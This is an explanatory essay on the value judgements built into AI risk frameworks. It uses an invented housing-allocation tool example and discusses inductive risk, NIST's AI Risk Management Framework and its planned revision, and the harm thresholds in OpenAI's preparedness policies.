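# Value judgements in AI risk and readiness frameworks

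## Where value judgements enter a risk or readiness assessment

An AI risk framework is a published set of categories, criteria and rules for rating how much harm an AI system could do. A readiness framework has the same form but rates how well prepared a system, a company or a country is for AI. Legislatures write some of these frameworks into law. Standards bodies publish others for voluntary use, AI companies write their own, and research groups use frameworks to score models or rank countries. Based on a rating, a regulator may bar a product, a laboratory may hold back a model, or a ministry may reallocate its budget.

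Every risk or readiness rating rests partly on facts, such as how often a system makes mistakes, and partly on value judgements, which are claims about what is good, bad, important or acceptable. Facts inform these judgements but do not settle them. The idea of risk itself contains a value judgement. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts the risk researchers Aven and Renn's definition of risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity for "something that humans value". Consequences have no severity to measure unless they affect something people value. For example, a program that alters ten thousand database entries harms nobody unless someone has a stake in those entries.

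### From a list of harms to a rating

Suppose a city has far more applicants for public housing than flats. It plans to buy a tool that reads each applicant's file, estimates how badly that person would fare without a home, and ranks the waiting list by that estimate. An assessor must first rate the tool's risk as low, medium or high, and a high rating stops the purchase.

The city and its figures are invented, but homelessness services in North America do increasingly use predictive tools to choose whom to help first, as Moon and Guha (2026) describe in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. In Los Angeles, many providers use a questionnaire that scores vulnerability from 0 to 17, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025). A score of 8 or more used to put a person in the queue for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable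 home with services such as case management.

The assessor first decides what to assess. She could examine only whether the software estimates need accurately, or she could include the caseworkers who will act on the ranking, or the city's decision to ration homes by predicted need. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) criticises research in this field for treating a prediction of who is at risk as if it settled who should get a home. Homes could be allocated by other rules. Been, O'Regan and Waldinger (2019), in *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing*, modelled the public housing waiting lists of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to predict the effects of alternative priority systems. A city could use a model like theirs to see who gains under each rule, but it would still have to judge which rule it ought to adopt.

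Next she defines harm. A wrongly low rank that leaves someone in a shelter for another winter obviously counts. She must also decide whether to count a six-month delay, or having to disclose a psychiatric history to move up the ranking. An assessor who cares about dignity will count a refusal that nobody can explain, even though it damages no one's health.

She also has to choose whose harm counts. Applicants presumably do, and perhaps so do people who never applied because the form came only in English. If she looks only at the average applicant, she will miss harm that falls mainly on one group. The Markup reported a disparity of this kind in *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People Experiencing Homelessness Lower Priority Scores* (2023). In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) argue that in engineering risk generally, someone must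 decide what counts as a loss and whose losses to include before anyone can calculate even an expected loss. Scope, the definition of harm and the choice of whose harm counts are all value judgements about **harm**.

The assessor then tests the tool on the files of 400 past applicants who turned out to be in serious need, 200 with a disability and 200 without. It ranks 24 of the disabled applicants (12%) too low to get a home in time, against 14 of the others (7%). If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about nine times in a hundred. She reports no significant difference if she follows the common convention that this figure must be below five in a hundred, but reports that the tool disadvantages disabled people if she sets the limit at ten. The same files therefore lead to different findings depending on how much evidence she demands.

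The city now adds a safeguard by having a caseworker recheck every low ranking, and errors fall from 38 in 400 to 12 in 400. The risk that remains is the residual risk. If 2,000 applicants a year are in serious need, the city will still pass over about 60 of them. Acceptable risk is the level of residual risk that a framework allows. Counting more files will not show whether 60 people a year is within that level.

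It may help to compare the tool with what the city would do without it. Suppose the tool passes over 60 such applicants a year, caseworkers without it pass over 100, and a paper checklist with the same recheck would pass over 40. The tool then passes over 40 fewer people than present practice but 20 more than the checklist. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, and here the choice of baseline determines whether the tool looks like a danger or an improvement. The choices of baseline, acceptable level of risk and required evidence are value judgements about **adequacy**, meaning whether evidence or safeguards are good enough for a stated decision.

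Finally, the assessor combines her findings. On a scale of 0 to 10, she gives loss of privacy a 2, wrongful delay a 4 and unequal treatment a 9. The framework labels a combined score below 4 "low" and a score of 6 or more "high". A plain average gives 5, so the rating is medium and the city buys the tool. If unequal treatment has double weight (the number that sets how much a criterion counts), the average is 6 and the city doesn't buy it. The purchase also stops if the aggregation rule, the formula that turns several scores into one, takes the worst score. Choices of weights and aggregation rule are value judgements about **weighting**, and they compound the earlier ones. If she had kept to the five-in-a-hundred convention, she might have given unequal treatment a 3 based on the same 400 files, and the plain average would have been 3, which is low risk.

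Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) studied the European Union's AI Act in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* and arrived at a similar list. The critical choices they name include selecting the concepts that specify a risk, quantifying and aggregating risks, balancing conflicting values, and setting acceptable levels of risk.

### Value judgement and factual uncertainty

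Some of the assessor's uncertainty is about facts. The true error rates might be 10% and 9%, or 14% and 5%. A few thousand more files would narrow the range, and a perfect record of the next ten years would settle the rates. But that record would not help answer the question about the 60 people. As a rough test, if two assessors could agree on every fact and still give different ratings, they differ on a value judgement.

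Troxell and colleagues make a finer distinction between hazard, probability, risk and governance. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as missing medical records that can mislead the housing tool, and it exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Probability is a formal way to represent uncertainty about that harm. Risk, on their account, arises only when someone organises uncertain harm to make a decision, and governance is what institutions then do with the result. Value judgements are clearest in risk and governance, but they can enter earlier because someone has to choose which hazards to look for.

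If a city mistakes a disagreement over values for one over facts, it will commission test after test without getting closer to agreement. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will accept a disagreement that 500 more files could have resolved.

### Inductive risk

How much evidence to demand is the hardest of these choices to recognise as a value judgement, because it looks like a statistical question. The philosopher Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument that it is a value judgement in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. To accept one, they must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch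 of belt buckles has no defects. Choosing a 5% significance level is the same kind of decision, because it means accepting a certain risk of error.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived and extended the argument, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A false positive makes the chemical look more dangerous than it is and leads to needless regulation, which costs industry money, while a false negative leads to weak regulation, which harms people's health. For any test, a stricter standard of proof reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Larger studies reduce both, but at the time a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

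More importantly, she found that such choices arise well before the verdict. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a rat study that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and each of the three readings gave different tumour counts. The seven experts in 1990 settled disputed slides by majority vote. A pathologist judging a borderline growth risks missing a cancer by calling it harmless or reporting a false one by calling it malignant. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally spread such errors evenly across dose groups, but at the higher doses the slides also showed liver damage that revealed the dose.

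The housing assessor faced a similar problem before she ran any test, because somebody had to label the 400 applicants as having been "in serious need". If a month spent sleeping in a car counts as serious need, the tool will probably show more errors, because it is most likely to give low rankings to people near the borderline.

Douglas limits the argument to cases where the chance of error is not negligible and something outside the research depends on the answer. In those cases, social and ethical values can affect how much evidence to demand and which mistakes to guard against, but they are never evidence for or against a conclusion. Later chapters turn this into a formula for an evidence threshold.

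### The case for keeping values out

Many scientists and some philosophers defend the value-free ideal, the view that social and ethical values should play no part in judging whether a scientific claim is justified. They still allow values to guide which questions scientists study and what society does with the answers.

The best-known defence of value-free science against Rudner (1953) is Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey granted that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. In his example, a physician deciding whether to inoculate a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a monkey both need to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but too weak for the child, so a scientist who simply accepts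 or rejects the claim will fail one of them. Applying the stricter standard to both would give the veterinarian the wrong answer. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should instead report a probability, which the physician and the veterinarian can each weigh against their own stakes.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, adds a political reason. In a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, and if experts build their own values into their findings, a few unelected people will set those goals instead. He also doesn't think that scientists need an exact probability. They can report a range, say that an outcome is possible, or state what follows from a given assumption. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from poorly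 known processes, where authors may simply report that little is known, to full probability distributions.

On this view, which is attractive, the housing assessor should not have written "medium". She should have given the city council the two error rates, the nine-in-a-hundred figure and the estimate of 60 people a year, compared with 100 now, and let elected councillors decide.

Rudner had foreseen part of the reply. He wrote that to report a probability of 0.9 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and allowed that those difficulties might be fatal to it. Douglas's slides are harder to answer. The council would receive a figure of nine in a hundred that already depended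 on someone's ruling about nights in a car, and councillors could not reclaim that decision without knowing it had been made.

Betz proposes hedging further, until the remaining claims are as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic. This is possible, but Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, points out that heavily hedged claims are of limited use to policy makers, so deciding how much to hedge is itself a value judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument but still concludes that science advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* disputes Betz's main example, the IPCC, because the panel also has to translate its findings from one form into another.

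Elliott describes a separate objection, developed by the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, that some claims are "mixed" because they describe the world using words that already contain a value judgement. For example, nobody can test whether friendship improves well-being without some view of what well-being is. "Ready", "safe" and "fair" are also such words. An analyst can state the definition they use, as economists do for gross domestic product (GDP), but choosing GDP over the United Nations' Human Development Index is still a choice about what matters.

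Elliott reports that most scholars who work on the question no longer think the ideal is tenable in its traditional form. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, however, holds that Douglas and others have refuted neither Jeffrey nor the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued that decisions about how to act presuppose value judgements but decisions about what to believe do not. This dispute matters less for AI frameworks than one might expect, because a rating of "high" that stops a purchase is a decision about how to act, and so needs values even on Levi's terms. Jeffrey and Betz do establish, as a rule of good practice, that the assessor should publish the error rates and her labelling rule separately from the rating, so that a council with other priorities can work out its own rating.

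### Systems, companies and countries

The housing tool is a system, and its rating depends on what it does to applicants. Another framework might rate the company that sells the tool on whether it tests its products and discloses faults. A third might rate the country on whether it has competent regulators, enough computing power and a right of appeal for people ranked by a machine. A good rating for one is weak evidence about the others, since a careful company can sell a bad tool in a well-prepared country.

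Ratings of systems, companies and countries all involve choices about harm, adequacy and weighting, but the most important choice differs between them. Ratings of systems depend heavily on which harms count. The AI Act, as Orwat and colleagues describe it, ranges from "unacceptable" practices, which it bans, to systems of minimal or no risk, which carry no binding duties. Its drafters had to decide which threats to health, safety and fundamental rights belong at each level. For companies, the evidence is often a written policy, so an assessor has to decide whether a good document is enough or whether to ask for proof that staff follow it. Country ratings are usually composite indices, which combine many indicators into a single score, and the weights can move a country up or down the table. They also require a judgement about what a country should be ready for. A state with many data centres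 is ready to run the housing tool, but if it has no appeals body, it isn't ready to protect the people on the list.

### When a value judgement is a fault

Value judgements are a necessary part of an assessment, because without them assessors could not decide what to look for or when to stop looking. Troxell and colleagues maintain that risk analysis can include values and remain scientific, provided that analysts make those values explicit and open to scrutiny. Rudner thought the real danger was making such judgements "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

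A value judgement is hidden when a reader of the framework cannot find it. If the housing assessor publishes "medium" without the averaging rule, nobody outside her office can tell that the worst-score rule would have stopped the purchase. A stated judgement is still unjustified if the assessor has no good reason for it, for example if she took the plain average because the spreadsheet offered it. It also matters who makes the judgement. Orwat and colleagues worry that choices about fundamental rights will lack democratic legitimacy, and call for further political processes to settle them.

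A judgement can be open and well argued but still unsuited to its use. In Jeffrey's vaccine example, a standard that is right for monkeys is wrong for children. The Los Angeles housing authority once used questionnaire scores to rank people, so that someone with a 12 went ahead of someone with an 11. More recently it has used the score as a factor in eligibility, alongside a revised questionnaire. A survey that reliably distinguishes a score of 4 from a score of 14 may be good enough to decide who is eligible but far too coarse to decide which of two people gets the next flat.

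## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: which harms are named

The housing assessor had to decide for herself which harms to count, but she could have started from a published list. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards institute, included one in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (January 2023). Congress had asked for a framework in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it after three workshops and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI system in any sector.

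NIST sorts the work of managing risk into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, training and who answers for what.
- **Map** establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** covers testing.
- **Manage** covers what to do about the results, including whether to go ahead at all.

The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short description of a desired outcome. For example, an organisation meets MEASURE 2.11 when it has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. Under MANAGE 2.1 it considers workable alternatives that don't use AI, a step that would have led the housing assessor to the paper checklist. Users may pick the subcategories that suit them. The framework sets no scores or weights, so two organisations can both follow it and reach different ratings.

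### Harms and trustworthy characteristics

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It groups possible harms into those to people, organisations and ecosystems. Harms to people include injury, death and threats to civil liberties, and can affect individuals, communities or society as a whole. Harms to organisations include security breaches. Harms to ecosystems include damage to the environment and the planet, such as the effects of the energy that heavy computing consumes. Whether to include the planet is a value judgement. An assessor who thinks that only people matter would count the pollution of a river as a harm only if it affected people.

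The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. These characteristics can conflict. For example, removing personal details from the housing files would protect applicants' privacy but might make the ranking less accurate. NIST acknowledges that measurement can show how large such a trade-off is but not how to settle it, because that depends on "the values at play in the relevant context". It asks organisations to settle trade-offs openly and give their reasons.

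NIST's one remark on how to combine the characteristics is that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, this is the worst-score rule from the housing example, under which the tool's score of 9 for unequal treatment stops the purchase. But NIST also writes that some characteristics matter more than others in a given situation, which suggests weighting them. An assessor could cite the framework in support of either method.

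### Leaving risk tolerance to the user

NIST does not tell its users how much risk to accept. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It asks organisations to follow any limits set by law or their profession and, where there are none, to "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. They then document the level they chose and check that the residual risk stays within it.

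Suppose two cities buy the housing tool with the caseworker's recheck, and in each city it would pass over about 60 people in serious need every year. The first city sets its tolerance at 100 because that is how many people its caseworkers pass over now. The second sets it at 50. Both cities document their choice, run the same tests and follow the framework, but the first uses the tool and the second does not.

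There are good reasons to leave the number open. NIST wrote one framework for both film recommenders and insulin pumps, and an error rate that is tolerable in a recommender would be intolerable in a pump. NIST also observes that tolerances change with technology and norms. It is a technical agency with no obvious mandate to decide how many people a city may leave in shelters.

Whoever sets the risk tolerance may not bear the risk. NIST notes that residual risk directly affects end users and communities, yet its definition of tolerance refers to the organisation's readiness and objectives. A city council answers to voters, some of whom may be on the waiting list, but a private landlord using the same tool does not. By not specifying a tolerance, NIST has made a value judgement that the decision should mostly belong to the organisation that builds or buys the system. The European Union's AI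 Act, by contrast, sets some limits itself.

NIST does set one limit of its own. Development and deployment should stop if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until the organisation can manage the risk. But NIST does not define "severe" or "catastrophic", so the first city could sincerely conclude that a winter in a shelter is not severe harm.

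### The White House instruction

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends that NIST revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the plan as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The word "climate" does not occur in its running text either. The full phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" occurs twice. The effect of the instruction therefore depends on whether NIST removes only explicit references or related passages as well.

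| Subject of the instruction | Explicit references in the 2023 text | Related passages that a wider revision could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | None | General mentions of harm to society |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | GOVERN 3, on workforce processes; an appendix on who takes part in design | Diverse teams (GOVERN 3.1, MAP 1.2); equity as part of fairness; possibly the evaluation of bias (MEASURE 2.11) |
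| Climate change | None | Harm to the environment and planet (including in MAP 1.1); energy use; environmental impact of training (MEASURE 2.12) |

Under a narrow revision, the housing assessor would lose a prompt about whom to involve. GOVERN 3 prioritizes diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility processes throughout risk management. Without it, she might not think to ask a disabled colleague, who could have spotted early that missing medical records mislead the tool. She would still have a prompt to test for bias. NIST would need to edit carefully, because cutting all of GOVERN 3 would also remove an unrelated subcategory on who oversees the AI system.

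A wide revision could change the rating. The assessor's scores of 2 for privacy, 4 for delay and 9 for unequal treatment averaged 5, or medium risk. If nothing in the framework prompts her to look at unequal treatment and she leaves it out, the average falls to 3, or low risk. Under the worst-score rule, the score falls from 9 to 4 and the rating from high to medium, so the purchase goes ahead. The tool would be just as likely as before to rank disabled applicants too low.

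Environmental harm would be easier to miss because performance tests do not measure it. A company training a large model might never record the energy it used unless guidance such as MEASURE 2.12 prompted it to.

Assessors could still test for bias without the deleted prompts, and GOVERN 1.1 would still direct them to the law, which already prohibits much discrimination in housing. NIST also gives a "fair housing profile" as an example of how a sector might adapt the framework. The deletions would matter most for harms that no law covers, and for assessors with too little experience to notice what is missing.

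### Where the revision stands

As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework. NIST (2026), a set of slides from March, lists "Revised NIST AI RMF" as future work. A notice above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework says a revision is in progress and cites the White House instruction. The framework's main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, also announces a revision but still offers the 2023 version for download.

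The next version of the framework may have a different name. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that on 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI", though legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), but it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Two NIST drafts from November use the new term, but neither is the revised framework. One, announced in a NIST bulletin (2026), classifies attacks on machine learning systems. The other, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), covers how to measure what a system adds to people's abilities. Some agencies still write "AI", according to Giella in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

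### Whose politics?

The administration presents the deletions as a return to neutrality. The instruction appears under a heading about protecting free speech and American values, and that section's introduction calls for government AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The National (2025) reported that the plan is meant to portray President Biden's AI strategy as burdensome and full of identity politics and environmental red tape.

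The 2023 text gives this complaint some support. GOVERN 3 covers how an organisation runs its workforce, and it endorses an approach that many Americans oppose on principle. NIST mentions equity several times but never mentions freedom of speech, unless "civil liberties" is taken to include it. It lists demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds as examples of diversity in a team, but not political outlook. A defender of the instruction could add that when a government body lists misinformation as a harm, it encourages companies to suppress lawful speech that officials believe is false. That is a serious argument against adding "misinformation" to the framework, but NIST had not used the term.

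The plan's other theme, cutting red tape, is a weaker justification. The framework is voluntary, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) observed that the United States has little red tape to remove compared with Europe.

Critics can reply that the deletions are political too. If NIST takes environmental harm off the list, it will have judged that assessors need no reminder to look for it, which is not a neutral judgement. The plan is also selective about slanted information. Two items after the instruction, the White House recommends that NIST study whether Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points or censor answers. The administration could answer that a foreign government's propaganda differs from what Americans say to each other. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends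 on a view about which distortions matter.

NIST developed the 2023 wording through public consultation, but before it began its revision, the White House had already decided what to remove. This counts in favour of the original, though perhaps not by much, because people who comment on draft standards are not representative of the public, and an elected president has some claim to set an agency's priorities.

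Part of the disagreement is factual. NIST states that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions more openly, which helps them identify risks, but cites no evidence. Researchers could test the claim by giving the same tool to teams of different composition and counting the faults each one finds. If diverse teams find more, that is a reason to keep the practice whatever one thinks of the vocabulary. Otherwise, NIST would need another defence of GOVERN 3, such as fairness to employees. Removing the word "equity" from the framework would also not change the tool's error rates, which are 12% for disabled applicants and 7% for others. NIST could remove the disputed terms and still ask assessors to report errors separately for each group, which would answer much of the administration's complaint without hiding any harm.

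### Making the scores more objective

Another response to the charge of bias is to leave less to the assessor's opinion. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that companies rely heavily on subjective scores for how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and that technical teams add more subjectivity when they explain the results to executives. They note that US policy now demands AI systems free from ideological bias, and that existing governance frameworks, including NIST's, are too flexible to meet this demand. Their method replaces the subjective estimates of likelihood and impact with specific, observable facts about an organisation.

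The procurement rule in the Action Plan that Murphy and Matthews cite concerns whether the language models the government buys are objective, so a company could sell an even-handed model while guessing at its risks. But the problem they describe exists with or without the policy. Asked to score the likelihood of wrongful delay from 0 to 10, one housing assessor might write 3 and another 6. If asked whether a caseworker has rechecked every low ranking this month, both can look at the log and will probably give the same answer. Observable criteria also make it harder for a company to understate its own risks, a tendency the method is meant to correct.

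Assessors can agree on a result that still depends on value judgements. Suppose the method's designer must turn "the tool makes too many errors" into an observable criterion. One option is to require that the tool rank fewer than 10% of applicants in serious need too low. In the test on 400 files it did so for 38, or 9.5%, so it passes. Another option is to require a rate below 10% for every group. The tool ranked 12% of disabled applicants too low, so it fails. Any two assessors would agree on the result under either criterion, because both require only simple arithmetic on the same files. The choice between the criteria depends on whether a low average can make up for a higher error rate among disabled people, and the 10% limit is itself a judgement about acceptable risk.

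The method moves value judgements from the person who scores a system to the person who writes the criteria. This is often an improvement, because a city council can read and dispute one written criterion far more easily than the private impressions of a dozen assessors, and can apply it to every tool it considers. The method still falls short of the value-free ideal, and people may mistake a consistent score for a neutral one. Murphy and Matthews would also need a list of harms before they could write any criteria. Their method could produce equally consistent scores from the 2023 framework and from a version that leaves out the environment.

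## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: what counts as severe harm

NIST does not define "catastrophic", but OpenAI puts numbers on the harms that concern it most. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding when a new AI model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, and whether those safeguards are adequate. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025.

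OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It says its wider safety work covers many lesser harms.

### Deaths and dollars

Either loss is enough on its own, so the definition treats some amount of money as deserving the same precautions as thousands of deaths. The smallest round figures that fit the wording are 2,000 people and $200 billion, or $100 million per person killed or gravely injured. OpenAI presumably did not mean to put a price on a life, but this ratio gives lives more weight against money than American road safety policy does. In 2024, the US Department of Transportation valued each death prevented at $13.7 million when weighing the costs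 of safety rules.

The definition has no rule for combining human and economic losses. An attack on a power grid that killed 1,500 people and cost $150 billion would reach three quarters of each threshold, so it would not count as severe. If OpenAI added the two fractions, the total would be 1.5, well above the 1 needed to count as severe.

Counting in dollars also gives more weight to the losses of wealthier people. If a failure wiped out a year's income for ten million farmers who earn $2,000 each, the damage would be $20 billion, a tenth of what the definition requires, whereas a failure that cost two million wealthy investors $100,000 each would meet it. A rigged election might not count as severe harm, because it need not kill anyone or destroy any property.

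### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tests its models regularly for a dangerous capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the levels in the definition.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
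- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Three capabilities currently qualify: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself.

The technical-sounding requirement that a risk be "measurable" affects which dangers get attention. A nuclear weapon could obviously cause severe harm, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a secondary list for further research, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It also points to physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material. The move has a practical case, since a threshold that nobody can test is not much use. But someone who cared only about severity would have kept nuclear weapons on the main list and looked for a government laboratory to run the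 tests.

The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and could in principle be put right, including many harms to people's rights.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Version 1 also tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe and do. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, arguing that its risks do not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of them need society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead relies on limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

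The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argued that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. He pointed to the Critical level in version 1, which described a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He argued that no society could cope with such a model, even with advance warning, and that the purpose of a preparedness framework is to look for risks long before they arrive.

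OpenAI's argument works for ordinary political persuasion, because a campaign that shifts 1% of voters kills nobody directly and other institutions can respond to it. The argument is much weaker for a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Such a model could persuade a laboratory technician to release a virus, which would be severe and irremediable by OpenAI's own criteria. OpenAI might still doubt that such a model is plausible, or that anyone could safely measure its abilities. Those doubts would be reasons to put persuasion on the research list with nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did not do that either.

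### A lower line for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restored persuasion as a covered risk under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference. The framework explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident.

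The new document did not replace the old one. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The company therefore uses two definitions of severe harm at once:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Thousands, including grave injuries | More than 50 |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | $1 billion of property damage or losses |
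| Must be a single incident? | Not stated | Yes |
| Dollars per person, taking the lowest figures | $100 million | $20 million |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Not tracked | Listed, but without risk tiers |

A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 300 people would be severe under the second definition but not the first. Sixty attacks that killed 40 people each would cause 2,400 deaths, which is arguably severe under the first definition, but no single attack would meet the second definition's 50-death threshold.

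Lowering the line by a factor of 40 makes little difference to how strictly models are treated for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the top tiers in the new document describe the same capabilities, almost word for word, as the top thresholds in the old one. Perhaps a model that could help kill 50 people could usually help kill thousands. If so, a single set of thresholds is enough, but the death toll in a definition matters less than the description of what a model must be able to do before anyone acts.

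Manipulation has no such description. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor models after they are released, so no manipulation test result would automatically block a model's release.

### High and Critical capability

The Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each tracked capability, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

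| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with 2021 tools | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
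| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by cutting the time for a generational advance to a fifth of what it took in 2024 |

OpenAI's biological thresholds depend heavily on whether a weapon is new. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly sets one threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one.

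New weapons are reasonably feared more because nobody has a vaccine or treatment ready. OpenAI warns that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions and that society would have few defences. But novelty is only a rough guide to severity. Smallpox is an old disease that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, while a new poison might kill a dozen. OpenAI partly allows for this by also rating a model Critical if it could make an existing regulated agent without human help.

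Even a precise description needs a test, and someone has to choose the score that triggers a warning. OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, could predict how mutations change what a protein does. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company set the warning level at 0.60, on a statistical measure where 1 is perfect prediction, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It admits that setting the level was difficult. Astra scored 0.40. If the experts had been more worried about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm, they might have preferred a warning level of 0.40, and the same score would have triggered a closer look.

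### How safe is "sufficiently" safe?

Once a model reaches a threshold, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether they do and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees that decision.

OpenAI does not say how small the remaining risk must be. The advisory group considers the model's abilities, the likely routes to harm, how well the safeguards work, and what rival models already make possible. It also takes disruption into account, trying to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, welcomed version 2's clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level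 of assurance. He concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation set numerical targets for accidents that would kill 100 or more people, either immediately or later through illness. The chance of such an accident at a site should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, and the regulator's objective is 1 in 10 million. The chance of an accident killing any one person off the site should be no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, with an objective of 1 in a million. Inspectors use these targets as a guide, and an operator that meets them must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

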